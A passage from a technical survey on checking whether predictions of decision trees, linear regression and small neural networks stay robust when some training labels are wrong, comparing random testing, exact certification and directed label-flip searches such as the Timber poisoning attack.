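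The experiment is a very weak test of soundness. Only a certified input can expose a false certificate, and a random sample of 100 would contain about nine certified people at 0.5%, about three at 1% and none at 3%. Even for those nine, the search used was one that found counterexamples for only four people in the whole sample. Meyer and colleagues describe no search aimed at certified inputs and rely instead on mathematical proofs that each step of the analysis is sound.

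Those proofs cover the formulas, but a program can implement its formulas incorrectly. Klinger and colleagues tested six mature program checkers on about 26,000 programs and found soundness or precision problems in four. SMACK, a software verifier, had both. In one test, a loop counted up to 100,000, and SMACK wrongly certified that the counter never equalled 13. SMACK had replaced 100,000 with 10 to simplify the check, so the loop it analyzed ended before reaching 13. The same replacement also caused it to report an error in a correct program.

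A proper test of soundness would start from the certificates. *Testing Your (Static Analysis) Truths* describes a system that does this for the programming language Ciao by running programs and checking the properties that an analysis has inferred about them. For Antidote-P, the tester would take only certified inputs, draw datasets from the bias set that each certificate covers, and look for any change in the prediction.

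Exhaustive testing is practical on COMPAS when at most 0.05% of the training labels may be wrong. That limit allows up to two wrong labels, so the bias set contains about 10.7 million datasets. At a thousand trees a second, training a tree on every dataset would take about three hours. This would fully check the tool's certificates at that level, which cover 81.9% of the test inputs, and show which of the other 18.1% of predictions are robust.

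When a soundness test is not exhaustive, finding no errors means little unless the test could have caught one. Taneja, Liu and Regehr (2020), in *Testing Static Analyses for Precision and Soundness*, tested the analyses inside LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and found many imprecisions but no new soundness errors. To show that their method could detect soundness errors, they reintroduced old ones that developers had fixed, and the method found them. A tester could do the same with Antidote-P by making one of its intervals too narrow and checking whether random testing exposes the resulting false certificates.

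### How Meyer and colleagues judged the method

Meyer and colleagues describe their experiments as initial and the technique as brute force. They found the results promising because they found counterexamples for a fair number of people, but they stress that there were many inputs they could neither certify nor falsify. They call random testing "an interesting proof of concept" and do not recommend developing it further in this form. They propose replacing the intervals with a richer description and searching for damaging changes in "a more scalable and intelligent way", ideally finding the smallest change that alters a prediction.

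## What a random search that finds nothing shows

With 1% of the COMPAS labels in doubt, a random search of 10,000 altered datasets found no counterexample for 85 of the 100 defendants in Meyer and colleagues' sample. The easier a counterexample would have been to find, the stronger the evidence that these 85 predictions are robust.

### The chance of missing every counterexample

Let $p$ be the probability that a single random draw is a counterexample for a given input. The draw misses with probability $1-p$, so $N$ independent draws all miss with probability

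$$(1-p)^N$$

If each random draw has probability $p$ of finding a counterexample, the chance that 10,000 independent draws find none is about 1 in 22,000 when $p$ is one in a thousand, 37% when $p$ is one in 10,000, and 99% when $p$ is one in a million.

The tester doesn't know $p$, but a failed search puts an upper limit on it. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which a search would fail only 5% of the time:

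$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 10,000 random draws without a counterexample, one can be 95% confident that $p$, the probability that a draw is a counterexample, is at most 3 in 10,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no serious blood vessel injuries. They applied the rule to published series and found that the true risk could be as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

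The rule gives a limit for one input at a time. If a tester wants to be 95% confident about 100 inputs at once, they can correct for this by allowing each input a 0.05% chance of error instead of 5%. The limit then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 7.6 in 10,000. This correction holds even if the tester uses the same retrained models for all 100 inputs.

The limit also applies to $p$, not to the number of counterexamples a second search would find. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) criticize writers who treat 3 as an upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. If $p$ were exactly 3 in 10,000, another 10,000 draws would find three counterexamples on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

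### Numerous counterexamples can still be rare

Pointwise robustness allows no exceptions, so a very small $p$ does not make a prediction robust, even if a surgeon could accept the risk.

$p$ also depends on how the tester draws the datasets. In the hiring example, it ranged from one in nine to two in nine for the same candidate and the same bias set. It can be zero even when counterexamples exist, for example if the tester fills in missing records only with copies of existing candidates but every counterexample needs a candidate unlike any in the data.

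Drawing every dataset with equal probability avoids this problem when the bias set is finite, but the set may be enormous. The number of ways to change exactly 46 of the 4,629 COMPAS labels is

$$\binom{4629}{46} \approx 6 \times 10^{110}$$

A search of 10,000 random draws covers almost none of these datasets, but a random sample can still measure a common feature of a very large population. If 1% of the datasets were counterexamples, the search would almost certainly find one. Counterexamples can be numerous, though, and still make up a tiny fraction of the datasets. Even if there were $10^{100}$ counterexamples, the search would have about one chance in six million of finding one.

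A failed search makes robustness more likely, but how much more depends on how rare counterexamples would be if they existed. Suppose that before the search someone considers a prediction equally likely to be robust or not. Let $p$ be the chance that a random try finds a counterexample when the prediction is not robust. If she considers every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, 10,000 failed tries raise her probability of robustness from 50% to 99.99%. If she thinks $p$ would be one in a million, they raise it from 50% to 50.2%.

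*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses this difficulty for any event that is possible but has not yet occurred in the data. It warns that different starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, even when all are meant to be neutral, and recommends using any available information. For a decision tree, this information includes the label counts, which show how many labels would have to change.

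### A worked example with one leaf

The following figures are calculations for an invented case. A training set has 4,629 records, as COMPAS does, and up to 46 labels may be wrong. The new input falls into a leaf (one of the tree's final groups) that contains 2,000 records. The tree's question stays fixed, so the prediction depends only on the majority label in the leaf. If the leaf has 1,045 positive and 955 negative labels, the majority's lead is 90 labels.

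Changing one majority label lowers the lead by 2, so someone who chooses which 46 labels to change can reduce a lead of 92 to a tie and reverse any lead of 90 or less.

Random changes do much less damage. Only 2,000 of the 4,629 records are in the leaf, so on average about 20 of the 46 changes land there. About half of those 20 hit minority labels and increase the lead, so the changes largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the total effect on the lead is about

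$$2\sqrt{46 \times \frac{2000}{4629}} \approx 9$$

A draw lowers the lead by a little under 1 on average, because there are slightly more majority labels to hit. The most damaging of 10,000 draws typically lies about 3.7 standard deviations from that average, which lowers the lead by about 33 more. The search can therefore be expected to erase a lead of only about 34.

The table gives the chance of reversing different leads, assuming that every draw changes exactly 46 labels.

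| Lead in the leaf | Changes needed if chosen | Chance that one random draw reverses it | Chance that 10,000 draws find a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 11% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 11 | 1% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 16 | 3 in 10,000 | 94% |
| 34 | 18 | 5 in 100,000 | 37% |
| 40 | 21 | 2 in a million | 2% |
| 50 | 26 | 4 in a billion | 1 in 25,000 |
| 90 | 46 | 1 in $10^{30}$ | 1 in $10^{26}$ |

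For leads from 34 to 90, the prediction is not robust, but 10,000 random draws will probably include no counterexample. At a lead of 90, every counterexample changes exactly 46 labels, all of them majority labels in the leaf. There are about $5 \times 10^{80}$ such datasets, but only about one random draw in $10^{30}$ produces one.

More draws help very little. A million would reach a lead of about 40, and a billion would reach about 50.

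In a real tree, the question can change as well, as it must have for some of the COMPAS counterexamples. Random changes are also a poor way to cause this, because they are spread over the whole dataset, while someone who chooses the changes can concentrate on the records that two competing questions sort differently.

### Why the gap grows with the data

The contrast holds for any number of changes $k$. If a share $q$ of the records is in the leaf, chosen changes can lower the lead by $2k$, as long as the leaf has at least $k$ majority labels. Random changes have a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{kq}$. Doubling the number of wrong labels doubles the worst-case damage but raises the typical random damage by only about 40%. The ratio between the two is

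$$\frac{2k}{2\sqrt{kq}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{q}}$$

In the example, the ratio is about 10. Suppose the dataset were 100 times as large, with the same 1% of labels in doubt and the same share of records in the leaf. Deliberately chosen changes could erase a lead of about 9,200, but the best of 10,000 random draws would erase one of only about 340. The search would then cover less than 4% of the vulnerable range, down from more than a third.

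A random search that finds no counterexample is weaker evidence of robustness on a large dataset than on a small one, even when the percentage of wrong labels and the number of draws are the same.

### When random errors are the right concern

Some people who ask about flawed data want to know how likely the errors are to have changed a particular prediction, rather than what the worst possible errors could do. This is the useful question when nobody chose the errors to change that prediction, for example when tired clerks occasionally ticked the wrong box.

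Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016) analyze this situation in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*. They assume each label is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, whatever the record's features and true label, and call this symmetric noise. If $\eta$ is below one half, the majority label's lead in a large leaf is multiplied by $1-2\eta$, so the majority stays the same. With 1% noise, a lead of 90 becomes about 88.

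The choice of question is similarly stable. Ghosh and colleagues prove that symmetric noise multiplies every question's reduction in Gini impurity by $(1-2\eta)^2$, so the same question still gives the largest reduction. These results hold exactly only in the limit of infinitely many records. With fewer records, random variation can still reverse a close result, as in the leaf example.

Random testing is also slightly too pessimistic for symmetric noise, because flipping recorded labels at random differs from undoing random errors. Such noise tends to shrink a lead, so the correct data would usually have a larger lead than the recorded data. If the recorded lead is 90, the true lead is probably about 92, but random flips lower the recorded lead to about 88 on average.

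Suppose the prediction in the leaf example has a lead of 90. No sound certifier can certify it, because 46 well-placed errors would overturn it. But random clerical errors at a rate of about 1% would almost never overturn it. If these are the only concern, the lack of a certificate is no reason to distrust the prediction, and random testing gives a more useful answer.

Discrimination is different because its errors mostly run in one direction. Suppose an official wrongly gave 46 people a positive label, the majority in the leaf is positive, and half of all the positive labels are in that leaf. Each correction in the leaf then lowers the lead by two. An average random draw corrects 23 labels there and lowers the lead by 46, and the most damaging of 10,000 draws lowers it by about 70. The errors add up instead of cancelling, so the drop in the lead grows in proportion to their number.

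A tester who suspects such errors should therefore use a targeted bias model and flip only positive labels, which will bring the search much closer to the worst case. If the tester flips both kinds of label, most draws will contain changes that offset one another, and the search may miss the suspected errors.

An attacker can do more damage by choosing individual records. *Learning stochastic decision trees* (2021) describes a model of adversarial noise in which the choice of records to corrupt can depend in any way on the original data. Researchers regard this as the hardest noise model for classification. An attacker who knows which leaf matters can put all 46 changes there, even if random draws rarely produce that pattern.

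A certificate covers all these cases, as long as the errors stay within the bias model. That makes it useful when nobody knows how the errors arose, though it may be needlessly strict when they are known to be random.

### What sampling can guarantee

A random search that finds no counterexamples can rigorously bound only how often they occur. If 10,000 randomly drawn datasets all leave the prediction unchanged, a tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 3 in 10,000 datasets drawn the same way would change it.

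In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain the same distinction for ordinary software. Verification checks whether any input makes a program fail, while reliability estimation estimates how often the program fails on the inputs it receives in use. One counterexample proves that the program can fail but doesn't show how often it does, and a low failure rate doesn't rule out failures.

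Establishing a very low failure rate by sampling alone takes many draws. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes three billion draws without a failure. Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of draws by combining sampling with proof. In their example, a program can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which occur about once in 176 runs. Their tool, DiSE, proves that all smaller inputs are safe and then samples only from the rest, where each run is 176 times as informative. On programs whose failures are rare but concentrated in particular regions, DiSE guaranteed the same precision as plain sampling with up to a hundred times fewer runs.

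A tester could divide a bias set in the same way. In the leaf example, reversing a lead of 50 takes at least 26 changes inside the leaf, and only about 5% of random draws put that many there. The rest are therefore harmless, so the tester can sample only from that 5%. Each draw is then about 20 times as likely to be a counterexample, but the chance is still only about one in 12 million, so the tester would still have to retrain millions of trees.

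Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, assess how robust a whole classifier is to small changes in its input. The model is fixed, so they don't consider changes to its training data. Their method draws inputs at random and measures how far each can change before the prediction changes. If every confident prediction in a large enough sample meets a chosen standard of robustness, they conclude that failures to meet it are rare among confident predictions in general. This conclusion can be wrong, but only with a small probability that the user sets in advance.

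The required sample size does not depend on the number of input features, the number of classes or the learning algorithm. Similarly, the $3/N$ in the rule of three does not depend on the size of the bias set. Sampling therefore remains possible for models too large to verify formally.

However, the guarantee depends on the distribution from which the sample was drawn. Blohm and colleagues show how to transfer it to another distribution if one can limit the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For altered training sets, a distance of only 0.01 could raise the limit on $p$ from 3 in 10,000 to 103 in 10,000. If an attacker chooses one damaging dataset, the distance from random errors is close to 1, and the guarantee gives no useful limit on $p$.

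A sampling method can also leave cases undecided. *ProCerDCL* (2026) presents such a method for checking compilers that optimize neural networks. The method tests whether the rate of changed outputs is above or below a threshold, and it counts any definite verdict as an error if the true rate is too close to the threshold to decide. It needed about 155,000 samples on average, compared with 445,000 for PROVERO, an earlier method that always returns yes or no. Inconclusive checks accounted for 61% of the samples drawn by ProCerDCL's main algorithm.

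*ProCerDCL* also measured how often its method wrongly certified something, by running 1,000 verifications at each of 12 known failure rates. A similar check would suit random testing of training data. For decision trees, a tester could construct leaves with known leads, calculate $p$ as in the table, and check how often the search finds a counterexample.

Work on learned controllers makes the same distinction between sampling and proof. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that probabilistic guarantees limit how often a system violates its safety conditions but don't necessarily cover the worst case. Worst-case guarantees require more, such as a known model of how the system behaves.

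Sampling works well with certificates when the tester samples people instead of datasets. Suppose a sound certifier certifies the predictions for all 300 people drawn at random from a population. By the rule of three, one can be 95% confident that it would certify the predictions for at least 99% of the population. Each certificate still covers every dataset in the bias set, including those that a random search would almost never draw.

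## Searching for the most damaging changes

In the leaf example, 46 well-chosen label changes reverse a lead of 90, but 10,000 random draws would almost never do so. In a directed search, the tester chooses changes by their expected effect on the prediction, so success depends on how well the tester can predict that effect before retraining. For linear regression, a formula gives the exact effect, so the tester can compute the worst changes. For neural networks and decision trees, the tester has to estimate the effects and check the estimates by retraining.

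### Linear regression, where the worst changes are known

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a salary, by multiplying each feature of a case by a coefficient and adding the results. Let $X$ be the table of features, with one row for each training record, and let $y$ be the list of labels. The usual method, least squares, picks the coefficients $\theta$ that minimize the sum of the squared errors on the training data. They have a formula:

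$$\theta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ is $x^\top\theta$. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, group the terms of this product so that the labels stand alone:

$$\hat y = \underbrace{x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top}_{z}\, y = z \cdot y = \sum_i z_i y_i$$

The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels, and $z_i$ is the weight of record $i$. The weights depend on the new input and the features in the training data, but not on the labels, so they are the same for every relabelled dataset. In one of the paper's examples, adding $10,000 to one employee's recorded salary raises the prediction for a new employee from $85,720 to $90,956, so the weight of that record is about 0.52.

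The bias model allows up to $k$ wrong labels and gives each label an interval for its error, from $\delta_i^l$ to $\delta_i^u$. Since a label can take any value in its interval, the bias set is usually infinite. Enumeration is impossible, but it is also unnecessary, because the effects of separate changes simply add up. Changing label $i$ by an amount $d$ moves the prediction by $z_i d$, whatever happens to the other labels. The largest increase that label $i$ can cause is

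$$\rho_i = \begin{cases} z_i\,\delta_i^u & \text{if } z_i \ge 0 \\ z_i\,\delta_i^l & \text{if } z_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

To find the highest possible prediction, one computes $\rho_i$ for every label, picks the $k$ labels with the largest values, and moves each to the end of its interval that raises the prediction. No other choice does better, because any label left out has an effect no larger than those chosen. The same procedure in the opposite direction gives the lowest possible prediction.

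Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with two training labels, 3 and 4, whose weights are −1 and 2. The prediction is $-3 + 8 = 5$. One of the labels may be wrong by up to 1. Lowering the first label by 1 raises the prediction by 1, and raising the second label by 1 raises it by 2. The prediction is therefore highest when the 4 is changed to a 5, which gives $-3 + 10 = 7$, and lowest when the 4 is changed to a 3, which gives $-3 + 6 = 3$. The range of possible predictions is [3, 7].

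For numerical predictions, robustness depends on a tolerance, the largest shift considered harmless. With a tolerance of 3, the prediction is robust because [3, 7] lies inside [2, 8]. With a tolerance of 1, it is not robust, and the labels 3 and 5 are a counterexample.

The method also works for classification, where the labels are the numbers 0 and 1 and the model rounds its output to the nearer of the two. The extreme predictions always come from moving labels to the ends of their intervals, so every changed label is still a 0 or a 1. The method does not cover missing or fake records, because adding or deleting a record changes the weights.

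Sorting the effects is also fast. In 2023, Meyer and colleagues reported that 100 predictions on a dataset of incomes took 2.5 seconds by sorting and 499 seconds with a general-purpose optimization program.

### The smallest set of labels

The same ranking gives the smallest number of label changes needed to alter a prediction. The search changes the label with the largest effect, then the next largest, and stops when the prediction changes. No smaller set can succeed, because the labels changed at each step have the largest combined effect possible for that number of changes. The certified radius is one less than this smallest number. A person contesting a decision gets the shortest possible list of records to check, although other lists may be equally short.

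This shortcut depends on least squares. For the linear classifiers that Gupta and colleagues studied, the corresponding problem is NP-complete.

The smallest set of label changes that alters a prediction is also specific to the learning algorithm. Meyer and colleagues took 100 test inputs from each of two datasets and found label changes that altered the linear regression prediction. They then trained logistic regression, another linear method that is more common for classification, on the same altered data. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, the smallest sets changed the logistic prediction for only 18% of the inputs, while changing 5% of the labels raised this to 98%. On the income data, the smallest sets changed the prediction for 4% of the inputs, and changing 5% of the labels did so for only 5%. A tester who uses linear regression to search for changes that affect another kind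 of model must therefore retrain that model to check each result.

### How many linear predictions are robust

The table gives the percentage of test inputs whose predictions are robust when different shares of training labels may be wrong. The Income task is to predict whether a person in Wisconsin earned more than $50,000. The mortgage task, which Meyer and colleagues added in 2023, is to predict whether a lender approved a loan.

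| Dataset | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and sevens (MNIST 1/7) | 98.3 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 |
| COMPAS | 96.2 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 6.7 |
| Mortgages | 93.9 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 33.7 | 16.2 | 0.4 |
| Income | 91.1 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 1.7 |

Every input that the method doesn't certify has a counterexample, so none are unresolved. On COMPAS with 1% of the labels in doubt, the method certifies 72.8% of the inputs and falsifies 27.2%. For decision trees with the same share of labels in doubt, Antidote-P and random testing together left about 82% unresolved. The two results are for different learning algorithms, so one can't conclude that 72.8% of the tree's predictions are robust too.

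The results for numerical predictions depend on how large the label errors may be. If 1% of the recorded incomes may be wrong by up to $4,000, 91.2% of the income predictions shift by at most $2,000. If the errors may reach $10,000, that share falls to 69.6%.

A user can also make the predictions more robust by penalizing large coefficients during training. The prediction is still a weighted sum of the labels, so the exact method still applies. On the images, with 2% of the labels in doubt, a penalty that lowered accuracy by two percentage points raised the share of robust predictions from 60.8% to 94.1%. On Income, the share rose from 23.3% to 58.9%.

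Meyer and colleagues also built a faster, over-approximate method. It computes the possible range of each coefficient once, then combines these ranges by interval arithmetic for each new input. For 10,000 Income predictions it took 22 seconds, compared with 442 seconds for the exact method. The resulting prediction ranges are loose because the method lets all the coefficients reach their limits together, even though they usually take different label changes to reach them. Antidote-P loses precision in a similar way when it counts the same allowance of errors in several parts of a tree.

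Here the exact answers show how much precision the faster method loses. On artificial data with three features, the exact method certified 79.1% of the inputs and the faster one 60.2%. With five features, they certified 74.7% and 31.7%. For the most accurate model of the images, which have hundreds of features, the faster method certified no inputs, even though most of the predictions were robust. A very low certification rate can therefore come entirely from the over-approximation. This does not prove that Antidote-P's low rate does, but it means that a low rate cannot be taken as evidence of fragile predictions.

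### Measuring what a random search misses

A tester can also use the exact answers to check random search, by running it with the same bias model on each input that the exact method has falsified and counting how often it fails to find a counterexample. Since the exact method also gives the smallest number of changes needed for each input, the tester could see at what number random search stops working.

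Meyer and colleagues do not report such a test, but a rough calculation suggests how it might turn out. Their COMPAS training set has 4,936 records, so 1% is 49 labels. Suppose the effects of flipping individual labels follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $s$. The 49 most damaging flips then have an average effect of about $2.7s$ and together move the prediction by about $130s$. The effects of 49 random flips mostly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only $7s$. The most damaging of 10,000 random sets of 49 flips would move the prediction by about $26s$, as much as eight well-chosen flips.

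According to the exact rates, changing eight labels (0.16% of the training set) alters between 4% and 8% of the COMPAS predictions, compared with 27% for 49 labels. On these assumptions, a random search would find a counterexample for only about one in five of the people who have one. The real effects may not follow a bell curve, so the experiment would still be worth running. It would take little compute, because each random draw needs only a new weighted sum, not retraining.

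The result would not carry over directly to decision trees, where the effect of one flip depends on the others. But if random search misses most counterexamples for a linear model, a tester needs a good reason to expect it to do better on a tree with the same data and number of flips.

### Neural networks

Training adjusts a neural network in many small steps, and one changed label can affect all of them, so there is no formula for calculating the network's predictions from the training labels. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) therefore estimates which labels most affect the prediction for a given person, then checks the estimates by retraining.

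Kim and colleagues get one estimate from linear regression. They fit a linear model to the same training data, compute the weights $z$ for the person, and rank the labels by the size of their weights. They justify this by the structure of their networks. Each hidden neuron either passes on a positive signal or outputs zero, so a network computes a single linear function for all inputs that activate the same neurons. However, the regression fits one linear function to the whole dataset, so its ranking is only a guess about the network.

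For the other estimate, Kim and colleagues measure how similar each training record is to the person by the share of hidden neurons that are in the same state, on or off, for both. Neurons closer to the output count for more. The idea is that a record that switches on the same neurons as the person passes through the same part of the network, so its label is more likely to affect her prediction.

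The search averages the two scores, flips the label at the top of the ranking and trains a new network. If the prediction stays the same, it flips the top two labels and trains again, and so on up to the limit. The number of flips at which the prediction changes is an upper bound on the smallest number needed, because a different choice of labels might have changed it with fewer.

As Kim and colleagues describe it, the linear score uses the size of a weight but not its sign. Flipping a label with a large weight of the wrong sign would push the linear model's output away from the cutoff. The search reduces this risk by flipping only the labels of records that resemble the person in their protected group, such as sex or race, and in their outcome. Using the sign as well, as the exact method for linear regression does, might improve the ranking.

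Kim and colleagues tested their search on 1,113 people from seven datasets common in fairness research. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 4 to 32 neurons. The researchers fixed the random seeds because randomness in training can change a prediction by itself. They compared their search with random sampling and with a search that flips the labels of the training records most similar to each person's.

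For the three smallest datasets, the bias model allowed one wrong label, so Kim and colleagues could try every eligible label to find out which people had a counterexample. But each search could try only about a tenth of the eligible labels. For the four larger datasets, up to 0.1% of the labels could be wrong, which is between 4 and 28 labels, and nobody knows how many people have a counterexample. Each search on these datasets had ten attempts at every number of label flips.

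| Dataset | Found by random sampling | Found by similarity | Found by ranking | Have a counterexample | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17 | 15 | 38 | 38 | 182 |
| Student | 13 | 10 | 20 | 24 | 121 |
| Salary | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Adult | 15 | 15 | 44 | unknown | 200 |
| Bank | 9 | 11 | 24 | unknown | 200 |
| Default | 5 | 8 | 18 | unknown | 200 |
| COMPAS | 10 | 5 | 27 | unknown | 200 |

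On the small datasets, the ranking found a counterexample for 61 of the 65 people who had one, and random sampling found one for 31. On the larger datasets, the ranking found one for 113 of 800 people, and random sampling found one for 39.

Random sampling did surprisingly well on the small datasets. By trying a tenth of the labels, it found a counterexample for almost half of the people who had one. If each of them had only one, it would have succeeded for about a tenth, so many must have had several. Random sampling also works best when the bias set is small, and with only one flip allowed, the set contains at most a few hundred datasets. The comparison therefore probably understates the advantage of a directed search when a counterexample needs many flips.

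Most of the success comes from the linear model. On the small datasets, the linear score alone found counterexamples for 59 people, the neuron score alone for 50, and the two together for 61. Kim and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the larger datasets.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are a better-known way to rank training records. They estimate how a prediction would change if one record counted slightly more or less in training. They do this without retraining, using the second derivatives of the training error, which describe how the error curves around the trained model.

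Kim and colleagues tried four versions of influence functions on the Student dataset. The fastest took just under an hour for each person and the slowest about 70 hours. Their own search took about four seconds, including all the retraining, so they left influence functions out of the comparison. They also call the method less effective but give no success rates, so the experiment shows that these implementations were slow but not that their rankings were worse.

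Estimating with influence functions takes too long to be worthwhile here. Training one of these networks took about a third of a second, and no person in the Student dataset had more than 197 eligible labels, so retraining once for each label would take about a minute at most. Influence functions make sense only when retraining takes much longer than computing them, which may be true of larger models.

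### Decision trees

Influence functions need derivatives, which decision trees lack because their splits are discrete. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) present what they believe is the first poisoning attack designed for decision trees in which the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. The attacker flips labels to reduce the model's overall accuracy, not to change the prediction for one person.

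The attack starts from a greedy search. It flips each label in turn, trains a tree and measures the accuracy, then keeps the flip that lowers accuracy the most and repeats. With $n$ records and $k$ flips, this means training about $n \cdot k$ trees, or 2.5 million for 5,000 records and 500 flips.

Timber gets the same result with less work, because one flip usually leaves most of the tree unchanged. A question's score depends only on how many labels of each kind fall on each side of it. A single flip can change these counts in only four ways, since the label is either positive or negative and the record is on either the left or the right. Timber calculates all four outcomes for every question while building the tree. For each record, it can then find the first point in the tree where a flip would cause a different question to be chosen. Timber retrains only the part of the tree from that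 point down. If 400 of 1,000 records reach that point, it retrains on those 400.

A faster variant stops each round at the first flip that does any damage, starting with the flips that take the least computation to check. Calzavara and colleagues tested both versions on random forests, which combine the votes of several trees, and flipped 10% of the training labels, all from the positive class. They measured the damage with the F1 score, which is 1 for a model that finds every positive case and raises no false alarms.

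| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after Timber | F1 after the fast variant | Time, simple greedy search | Time, Timber | Time, fast variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 15 min |
| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 3 min | 3 min | 1 min |

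Calzavara and colleagues also tried flipping labels at random, but left it out of their results because it did so little damage. Two attacks that choose labels without using the learning algorithm did more damage than random flipping but less than Timber. On Musk2, the more damaging of the two reduced the F1 score to 0.49.

The Musk2 results also show that greedy search does not always find the worst changes, because the fast variant did more damage while examining fewer flips in each round. In a tree, two flips may have no effect separately but change one of the tree's questions together, so the most damaging first flip may not belong to the most damaging set. This can't happen in linear regression, because the effects of the flips add up.

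### From overall accuracy to one person's prediction

Greedy search is less suited to changing one person's prediction than to lowering overall accuracy. Accuracy usually falls a little with each successful flip, so the search can measure its progress. But if reversing one person's prediction takes 20 flips, no single flip changes it, and a greedy search that looks only at the prediction can't tell which flips help. Calzavara and colleagues leave attacks on a tree ensemble's individual predictions to future work.

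A tester would need a measure that changes gradually, such as the majority's lead in the person's leaf for a tree with fixed questions. In the leaf example, flipping 46 majority labels in that leaf gives a counterexample on the first attempt.

If the question can change, the tester can measure how much better the current question scores than a competing one that would reverse the person's prediction. The most promising labels to flip are those of records that the two questions sort differently. In the hiring example, the competing question is whether the score is at most 2. Only the earlier candidate who scored 3 is sorted differently by this question and the tree's, and flipping that candidate's label immediately gives the counterexample.

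Both measures depend only on counts, so a tester could compare thousands of possible flips without retraining and train a tree only to check the best ones. This check is still necessary because flips that help one competing question may also help a third, which might leave the prediction unchanged. A tester could run this search on the COMPAS inputs that Antidote-P and random testing left unresolved. The search is close to the more intelligent one that Meyer and colleagues called for in 2021.

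### What retraining costs

Retraining takes up most of the time in these searches. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, ranking the labels took an average of about 6 seconds or less per person. Training a network took less than a second, but a search on the Adult dataset required training up to 280 networks for one person. These searches took 196 seconds on average, or about 11 hours for 200 people. If a model took a day to train, 280 runs would take about nine months.

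A simple greedy search on trees also needs many runs. With the 4,629 records and 46 flips of the COMPAS experiment, it would train about 213,000 trees for each person, which would take three and a half minutes at a thousand trees a second. The tester can train fewer trees by treating records with the same features and label as interchangeable, since a tree learner only counts them.

Random testing can reuse its retrained models across people, but a directed search chooses its flips for one person, so its models are less useful for anyone else. Kim and colleagues gave random sampling and their own search the same number of attempts per person. If the same models could be used for all 200 people tested on Adult, random sampling could test each person on up to 200 times as many datasets without retraining more models. Sharing would have helped less in this experiment because the rules about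 eligible labels differed from person to person.

### When a directed search finds nothing

A directed search that finds no counterexample does not prove robustness. On Student, the search missed four people whose prediction depended on a single label, because it tried only the top tenth of the eligible labels and the decisive ones were ranked lower.

Full enumeration on the small datasets shows who had a counterexample, so it is possible to measure how strongly a failed search indicates robustness. Of the 313 people tested, 65 (21%) had a counterexample. Among the 282 people for whom random sampling found nothing, 34 (12%) still had one. Among the 252 for whom the ranking found nothing, only 4 (1.6%) did. A failed search using the ranking was therefore much better evidence of robustness than a failed random search. These percentages apply only to small networks, these three datasets and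 one wrong label. On the larger datasets, nobody knows how many counterexamples the ranking missed.

When a random search finds no counterexample, the rule of three gives a statistical upper limit on how common counterexamples are. The rule doesn't apply to datasets selected by a ranking, so a failed directed search gives no such limit. If the ranking underrates a certain kind of record, trying more labels from the top of the list may not help either, whereas random sampling can pick any eligible label. On Student, random sampling found counterexamples for two of the four people whom the ranking had missed, which is a reason to run both searches when there is time for both.

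## Methods that return either a proof or a counterexample

When a certifier finds no proof and a search finds no counterexample, the input stays unresolved. Running both on the same inputs still limits how many of the predictions can be robust:

$$\text{certified share} \;\le\; \text{truly robust share} \;\le\; 1 - \text{falsified share}$$

The first inequality holds because a sound certifier certifies only robust predictions, and the second because a prediction with a counterexample is not robust. If a tool certifies 60% of the inputs and finds counterexamples for another 25%, between 60% and 75% of the predictions are robust. The width of this range is the share of inputs left unresolved, here 15%.

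The certified and falsified shares have to come from the same inputs, learning algorithm and bias set. The COMPAS figures for decision trees nearly meet this condition, but the certified share is for the whole test set and the falsified share is for a sample of 100. By these figures, the robust share is between about 3% and 85% when 1% of the labels are in doubt.

A more precise certifier raises the lower end of the range. Drews and colleagues' disjunctive mode, for example, certified 52 of 100 digits instead of 15. A better search for counterexamples lowers the upper end. On the larger datasets in Kim and colleagues' experiments, random sampling falsified 39 of 800 predictions, so at most 95% could be robust. Their ranking falsified 113, which lowers the limit to 86%.

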